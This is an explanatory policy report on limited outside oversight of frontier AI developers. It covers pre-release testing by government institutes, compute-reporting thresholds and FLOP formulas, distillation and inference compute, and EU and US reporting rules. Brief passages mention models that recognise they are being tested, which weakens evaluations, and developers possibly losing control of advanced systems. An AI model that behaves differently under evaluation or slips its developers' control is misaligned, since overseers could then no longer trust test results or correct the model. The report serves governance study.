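# Testing AI models before release and reporting large training runs: how limited outside oversight of frontier AI developers works

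## What these two forms of oversight are and why they are called limited

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. There are few of them, and they learn what a new model can do before anyone else. Governments and independent researchers have two narrow tools for finding out more. Under compute reporting, a developer tells a government about very large training runs, models above a certain size or large computer clusters. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its release to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards work (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully). This testing counts as outside oversight when a third-party evaluator does it, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a private firm. Both tools are called limited because they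 yield information about only a few models, and neither carries a general power to license AI development or stop it.

### How developers build and release a frontier model

Developers start by collecting enormous numbers of examples, mostly from the internet, then clean and filter them. They then pre-train the model, which processes billions or trillions of these examples and gradually learns the patterns in them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

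Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, testing the model between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. They also train it to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers, or tools that let it browse the web and run programs.

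After that, the company can keep the model for its own staff (internal deployment), sell access to it over the internet, or publish its weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily, so testing it then is too late to prevent much harm. Developers keep changing the models they sell access to, often by further training.

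Compute reporting covers the training stage, above all pre-training, which needs the most data and a great deal of computing power. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers). Legal duties begin above a compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet. But it is a weak predictor of what the model will be able to do, and since early 2025 more of the gains in capability have come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Pre-deployment evaluation comes later and examines a finished or nearly finished model. Both forms of oversight miss much of the process: the choice of data, the months of use inside the company, and most of the updates that follow release.

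### What outsiders cannot see

Once a model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors write about it. None of this happens with a model that only the company's staff can use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that governments cannot reliably tell which systems run inside a company, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the company's announced safety procedures. The internal version may also be riskier. In research, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Such internal uses are no longer minor, and Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had written about 90% of the company's internal code.

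Regulators in other industries see more. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before and during testing. It is uncertain whether AI models in internal use even undergo comparable tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that companies assess these models less systematically than released ones, but acknowledges that this is speculative because the companies hold the evidence that would settle it.

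Developers publish their own safety reports, usually alongside a new model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these are not enough. A developer may fail to foresee how people outside will use or misuse its system, and a team that works closely together can talk itself out of its doubts. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to release the model quickly and also decides whether the model is too risky to release. Its safety team may come under pressure to narrow its questions or sign off early. A reader of the published report usually cannot tell under what conditions the company ran a test, or whether it softened a bad finding. More disclosure would help only up to a point, because some details, such as how a model might assist a weapons project, are dangerous to publish, and others take an expert to interpret. Brundage and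 colleagues conclude that outside experts need access to material that the public does not get.

Voluntary commitments from 2023 provide some evidence of how well public promises work when no one checks them. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The first was to test AI systems before release, partly through independent experts. Others covered sharing information with governments, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the systems could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

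Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The 16 signatories scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. It does not show that a company broke its promise, because the companies had mostly not undertaken to publish such evidence and had good reason to keep their security measures private. Nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not always tell whether a promise had been kept.

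Governments soon set up their own testing bodies and reporting rules. Britain's AI Safety Institute began building its testing team in November 2023, and the United States founded an institute of the same name that year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, also issued in 2023, required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. *Certified Safe*, a proposal for licensing frontier AI, noted in August 2024 that no model had yet reached that threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Within months, the British body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with national security as the declared purpose of its testing. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. With the federal order gone, states enacted their own reporting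 laws, California in September 2025 and New York in December.

### What bounds the two tools

Both forms of oversight cover few companies. A compute threshold deliberately excludes developers below it, and testing in the United States and Britain is largely voluntary. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to give CAISI early access to their models, bringing the total to five companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

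The testers also look for only a few kinds of harm. CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. UK AISI has also looked for manipulation of users and systems that act on their own. US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that passes all these tests might still foster emotional dependence in its users, which the California and New York laws also leave out.

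Testing time is also limited. Under the June order, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. UK AISI can run its automated tests in a few days, but its most thorough testing, which involves human experts, can take several weeks. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an evaluation as a snapshot and says the science is too young to certify any system as safe. According to the paper, outside testing is still useful because it can check a company's claims, help the company fix weak safeguards and keep a government informed.

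Much of what the testers learn stays secret. Private evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts. In the United States, the cyber threshold that brings a model under the June order is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) complains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Officials settled the testing framework in August 2026. They had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

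Finally, the tester usually cannot block a release. The June order bars reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. If a test finds a problem, the tester can tell the developer and perhaps other officials, but the developer decides what to do.

In June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited first access to a small group of partners, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Earlier that month, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that the voluntary scheme might already amount in practice to a worse version of drug-style approval, because nobody outside knew what made a model too dangerous to release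 or what would make it safe enough.

The argument has some force, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find a request hard to refuse. But OpenAI agreed to a temporary delay and openly objected to making it permanent, so its position was different from that of a firm that needs a license. The order to Anthropic was compulsory, but a voluntary testing scheme does not give officials the power to issue such an order. Officials who want to block a model need authority from another law.

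### How licensing differs

*Certified Safe* defines approval regulation, the strict form of licensing, as a rule that a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has consented based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft this way, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines this way. Under limited oversight, by contrast, developers release models when they choose, unless someone persuades them to wait.

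Drug approval in the United States developed in stages. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended this period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety. People who regard today's voluntary testing of AI models as a first step can point to this history, though it is only partly reassuring because each step followed a disaster.

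An AI licence on the same pattern would start much earlier than a test before release. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a developer would need permission to begin any training run above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator and the company would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment for each, and the company could release the model only after meeting them all. The experiments are the weak point, because *Certified Safe* lists reliable ones among its main unsolved problems. If UK AISI is right that nobody can yet certify a system as safe, a regulator would have to refuse every model or approve some on insufficient evidence.

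The US government considered an FDA-style process for AI models in 2026 but backed away from it. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that new models should go through a process and be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The draft order, however, was voluntary and expressly disclaimed licensing. President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, saying that the order could have been a "blocker" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The draft had offered the government 90 days of early access; the version he signed on 2 June offers 30. In July the departing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

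### Three senses of "stable"

Whether limited oversight is stable depends on what the word means, and people who disagree about it are often answering different questions.

One meaning is that oversight persists, with developers and governments continuing to take part. Voluntary participation can end suddenly. The Trump administration at one point asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, but had reversed course by 11 October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent basis in law in May 2026.

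Another is effect, meaning that the oversight continues to uncover information and change what developers do. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But an arrangement can continue after it stops having an effect. The companies' 2023 commitments remained in place after Executive Order 14110 was revoked, with nobody assigned to check on them. Tests can also continue on schedule while testers learn less from them, for instance because models more often recognise that they are being tested.

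The most demanding sense is sufficiency, which means that the oversight keeps the danger acceptably low. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) deny that limited oversight can do this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development. They use the name "Light-Touch" for a world much like the present one, in which governments regulate AI companies only lightly, and they have seen no credible account of how such a world stays stable in the long run. Their argument is partly about persistence, since they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important militarily and economically. It is also about sufficiency, since they think that companies will openly release models capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, and that developers may lose control of their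 most advanced systems.

One of these claims can be true without the other. If a stricter regime replaced light-touch oversight in time, the oversight would not have lasted, but it would have been sufficient while it was in place. How much protection is sufficient depends on how dangerous the models become. Barnett and Scher start from the view that superhuman AI built in the near term would, by default, probably lead to human extinction. Someone who thinks that unlikely will require much less from testing before release.

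## How training compute is counted and where the reporting line is drawn

A developer that must report large training runs first has to work out how much compute each run used. Engineers have two standard ways to do this, starting from either the model or the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a company to use either.

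### The two formulas

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also contains parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6ND

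where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 10^12 (a trillion) parameters and 1.67 × 10^13 training tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26 FLOP.

N includes only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few parts of the network, so counting every parameter would overstate the compute. The formula also leaves out the extra compute needed to relate distant words in very long texts, which is usually a small part of the total in a large model.

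The European Commission (2025) applies the formula to several small models, and two of them show why size alone would be a poor trigger. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model had only 600 million parameters but took more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

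C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

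Nvidia's H100 chip has about this peak speed, but the largest companies own the equivalent of far more than 100,000 of them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, puts OpenAI's computing power in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. If OpenAI had used all of it for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run would have passed 10^26 FLOP in less than two days. In practice, OpenAI also needs chips to run experiments and serve about a billion users.

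A chip's speed is a rate, in operations per second, and training compute is a total number of operations, though people often write the two in nearly the same way. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting line for large computer clusters at 10^20 operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The 100,000 chips in the example have exactly that combined peak speed.

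Utilisation is the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, uses a separate utilisation figure for each stage of training and estimates 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model. Assuming 30% throughout would have given less than half that total. The difference had no legal effect, because even full utilisation would have put the total far below 10^25, but for a run close to a threshold it could determine whether the run counts as over it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a run that a company reports at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have passed 10^25. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report the results of both methods, since a wide gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false report.

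### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for basing thresholds on compute. The case rests partly on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall along a regular curve as training compute grows. Models that predict text better tend to have wider abilities, and more people come to rely on them, so a failure or misuse can do more damage. Erben and colleagues, in a later paper with the same main title, note that compute predicts average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Compute therefore cannot show whether a particular model can help someone break into a power company's network.

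The other reasons are practical. Compute is a single number that a company can calculate easily, and outsiders such as cloud providers can in principle check it without seeing the model's design. The company also knows it early, because it has to spend months planning a large training run and reserve the chips.

Compute is also expensive. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour per chip, the 29-day run described above would cost about $140 million in chip time alone. Universities and most start-ups therefore fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and need no explicit exemption.

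Lawmakers would presumably rather limit risk directly, as regulators do in other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such limits the ideal basis for decisions but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to support them. They would use capability thresholds, based on what tests show a model can do, as the main trigger for extra safeguards, and compute as a first filter to identify the models worth testing. Heim and Koessler similarly want a compute threshold to lead to notification and evaluation, and the evaluation results to determine the safeguards.

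Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker doubted that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Thresholds don't account for the many techniques that greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy, but they think Hooker neglects that existing rules use thresholds to select models for scrutiny.

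Compute can work as a first filter even if it measures risk badly. The bigger concern is the models that the filter misses. If a harmless model is above the line, its developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing, but a dangerous model below the line may get no outside examination at all.

### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which in effect applied to the next generation of models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when President Biden signed the order, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the threshold. California and New York later used 10^26 in their own laws.

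The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think it likely that the drafters chose this number to include the best models of the day. GPT-4 took about twice that much compute to train. The European Commission usually uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose at all.

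| Training compute | Use in law | Time on 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation | A model of about this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU test for a general-purpose model | 42 minutes | A model with about a billion parameters |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 2.9 days | GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Executive Order 14110 (revoked); California and New York laws | 29 days | Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 |

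Models are not known to become dangerous at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and people with other aims choose very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which name thresholds. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and regulate it from 10^22, while two others would set the ban at 10^27.

The number of models above each line is uncertain because most developers no longer publish their training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 and none was known to exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25, and it puts two of them above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4. Another 22 models might belong on the list. For many language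 models whose developers gave too few details, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores. Estimates made this way are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described one advantage of a high threshold: only a few companies would reach it, and only once or twice a year. If Epoch AI's forecast is roughly right, that advantage is disappearing even at 10^26.

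### Better algorithms and bigger runs

Two trends push the ideal threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year, so a regulator who wants to catch every model as capable as GPT-4 would have to keep lowering the threshold. But companies mostly use these savings for even larger runs. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A regulator who wants to examine only the leading models would therefore have to keep raising the threshold.

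A legislature has to decide which of these it wants, and the AI Act leaves some doubt. It defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that rises as those models improve. But a model does not become safer because a rival has trained a larger one. Society may adapt, for instance by using newer models to find and repair the software flaws that an older one could exploit, and Heim and Koessler count such adaptation as a reason for raising a threshold. Whether society has adapted needs checking each time a threshold is raised, because defences against biological weapons may not improve as quickly as defences against software attacks.

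Erben and colleagues favour a threshold that moves with the frontier. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly because a regulator can properly examine only a limited number of models. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but a model trained today with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside the presumption, even though it took more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 and its developers could draw on years of improvements in algorithms.

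Training compute is also a poor guide to which frontier models are most capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. This would be a serious problem for a law that made safeguards stricter with every additional FLOP, but it matters little for a threshold that only selects models for oversight, provided all the leading models are above it.

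### Reinforcement learning and computation after training

Until recently, pre-training accounted for nearly all of a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training compute, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They also thought that remeasuring a model after every adjustment would be impractical.

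This advice soon became outdated. Developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for the R1 model on post-training. Their study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that directly adjusts the released model's parameters. They admit that they would probably not have foreseen the change a year earlier.

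The solution is to write the rule so that it counts compute cumulatively, as the EU does. The European Commission includes pre-training, later training by the same developer, and the compute used to generate private training data. A developer that generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

Computation at the time of use is a harder problem because many models produce better answers when they reason for longer or make several attempts, which adds nothing to training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation can make up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute. In mathematics and programming, it can make up for an even larger reduction. A model trained below the threshold might therefore perform like one trained well above it.

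The user has to pay for that computation again with every answer, which limits how widely such a model could be used. This is less reassuring when a few good answers would be enough, as in planning a single attack or solving a research problem inside a company.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators take this computation into account when deciding whether a model meets a threshold. That would be difficult to apply, because a developer cannot know in advance how long its customers will let the model reason, and the same model may use little computation for one customer and a lot for another. *Beyond Training* (2026) offers a more workable approach, which keeps training compute as an early screen and leaves what happens after training to other rules. A regulator could, for example, ask developers to test a model with as much computation as its heaviest users are likely to give it.

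### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run.

For a student model, the EU rules count the compute used to train it and to generate private data for it, but not the compute used to train its teacher. There is a good reason for this exclusion: if the teacher's full compute were added to the student's total, the developer of a tiny model with modest abilities could have the same duties as the teacher's developer. But the exclusion also means that a student's total may be well below 10^25 FLOP even if the student is nearly as capable as a teacher well above it.

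Pistillo and Villalobos propose multiplying a distilled model's training compute by up to about ten to correct for the compute that distillation saves. With the full correction, a distilled model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train would count as 2 × 10^25. But some student models gain much more from their teachers than others, so any single multiplier would be too harsh on some and too lenient on others. Lawmakers could instead treat distillation from a model above the threshold as a reason to look more closely at the student, regardless of the student's own compute.

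Neither fix would work well if the developer hides which teacher model it used. Distillation has also become a diplomatic dispute between the US and China. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

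The officials are right that distillation is standard, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. How much the Chinese companies gained from it is also disputed. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between the two countries' models had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American official is right, the Chinese models are much more capable than their training compute suggests.

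### Fine-tuning and unclear counting rules

Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected data, counted towards the reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose model was below the threshold after pre-training could have argued that later training didn't count. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because they had found a statistically significant gain of about 2% in general performance at around that level.

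They found a similar gap for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again. They estimated that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. California's first frontier AI bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, explicitly addressed fine-tuning. It would have covered a new version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

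The Commission has closed much of this gap by treating a model as the same one throughout its life, starting with its large pre-training run. Any training compute the original developer adds later counts towards the same total, which the developer must keep tracking after release. A separate rule covers modifications by other companies.

Every such definition still needs exceptions. The Commission leaves out computation for safety tests, so developers have no reason to test less in order to stay below the line. It also leaves out failed experiments, publicly available synthetic data and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. Most of these choices are reasonable, but each creates a boundary that developers may have an incentive to exploit. Erben and colleagues expect that regulators will have to revise the definition often as new training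 methods blur the categories. The Commission's general rule, that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, will probably last longer than its list of examples.

### Other triggers

In his veto message, Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, or on a system's actual risks. The closest practical substitute for risk is a capability trigger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use one in their own safety frameworks, which call for stronger protections when a model reaches certain abilities, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. The classified cyber threshold in the US order of June 2026 is also a capability trigger.

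A capability trigger can catch a distilled model or one that reasons for a long time, and it can leave out a large but harmless one. But somebody has to test the model first, so it must already exist and the regulator must know which models to test. The tests also cover only the dangers their designers thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the primary threshold for this reason. The two kinds of trigger fit together fairly well, because a regulator can use compute to decide who has to test and then use the results to decide what happens next.

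The EU combines a compute threshold with other criteria. The Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line, and a developer above the line can argue that its model should be exempt. When deciding, the Commission can consider the number of users, among other criteria. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* explains that some harms, such as those from a biased model, become systemic only when very many people use it. However, nobody knows before release how many users a model will have.

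Other triggers depend on the company instead of the model. California's 2025 law uses both kinds, reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test protects small firms, but it can miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model before selling anything. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, and would include experiments and internal projects that a compute count for a single model misses. However, it would require a legal definition of AI research, and it could burden a large company that spends heavily on AI without building models near the frontier.

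*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Newsom convened after the veto, considered generic company-level thresholds undesirable in current conditions. The experts also opposed using training compute alone and thought it would work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply.

Lawmakers can also keep compute as the measure and change the threshold. The European Commission can update the threshold described in its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) through a delegated act, without a new law, so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues propose reviews twice a year, or a threshold that moves automatically, for example at one tenth of the largest known training run. An automatic threshold would move without a political decision, but a rival's training run could change a developer's duties, and regulators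 would need reliable figures for runs that companies keep secret. Scheduled reviews are slower but easier to plan for.

So far the Commission has not used this power. By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to a change. *Beyond Training* listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force in September.

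## What developers must report and what governments can check

A law can use training compute to require a report of a particular training run, or only to decide which companies its other rules cover. Only the first kind of law can give a government advance notice of a run, though summaries of AI law often call both "compute reporting". Executive Order 14110 required reports of training runs from American developers, and the EU's AI Act now requires a notification for each very large model. California and New York use their 10^26 FLOP thresholds only to decide which developers their laws cover. A developer in California can plan and finish a run of that size without telling the state how much compute it used.

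### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed quarterly reports

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing or showing an intent to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

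Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how the company secured those weights. They had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful or unsafe behaviour. Until official guidance on such tests existed, this meant any tests the company had already run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself, so a company that tested less had less to report.

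Owners of large computer clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. The order also required the department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who rented their computers for a large training run.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The bureau argued that military suppliers would need to build these models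 into their products, so the government had to know who was making the models and how reliable and secure they were.

Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 FLOP or planned to start one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. Once a company had nothing further to report, it would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop writing to the bureau.

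The proposal also closed two gaps in the order. It explicitly counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. It also dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre, so machines in different buildings would count as one cluster if a fast enough network connected them.

The burden would have been light. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that compliance would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, about the working time of two or three employees.

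The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instructions to collect reports on training runs, test results and clusters, and to write the cloud rules. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the same reports again if Congress keeps the act in force. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 did not reinstate these reports.

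### The EU's notification duty

Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. Since companies reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects them, in its 2025 guidelines, to estimate the total before a large pre-training run begins. A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting in case the total passes it later. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

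The notification contains the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an explanation of how the company arrived at the estimate. The guidelines do not require the company to report the location of the computers, the security of the weights or any test results, all of which the American order covered.

A company can use the same notification to contest the classification of its model as posing systemic risk. It must show that the model does not match the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. As evidence, the company should supply benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is not complete. It cannot argue that the model is harmless because filters block dangerous questions, since the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists.

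The company must meet all the duties that apply to providers of systemic-risk models while the Commission considers its case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Successful challenges may become more common as rivals train larger models, because the guidelines do not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level.

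The duty applies only to models a company places on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count if the model is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. A model that handles insurance claims inside an insurer would probably count, but it is much less clear whether a model that only helps its developer's staff with AI research would.

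The Commission can get most of its information about a model only later, and much of it only on request. Developers must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training process, data, compute and energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office when asked. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers that follow the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also send the office a report on the model's risks before release.

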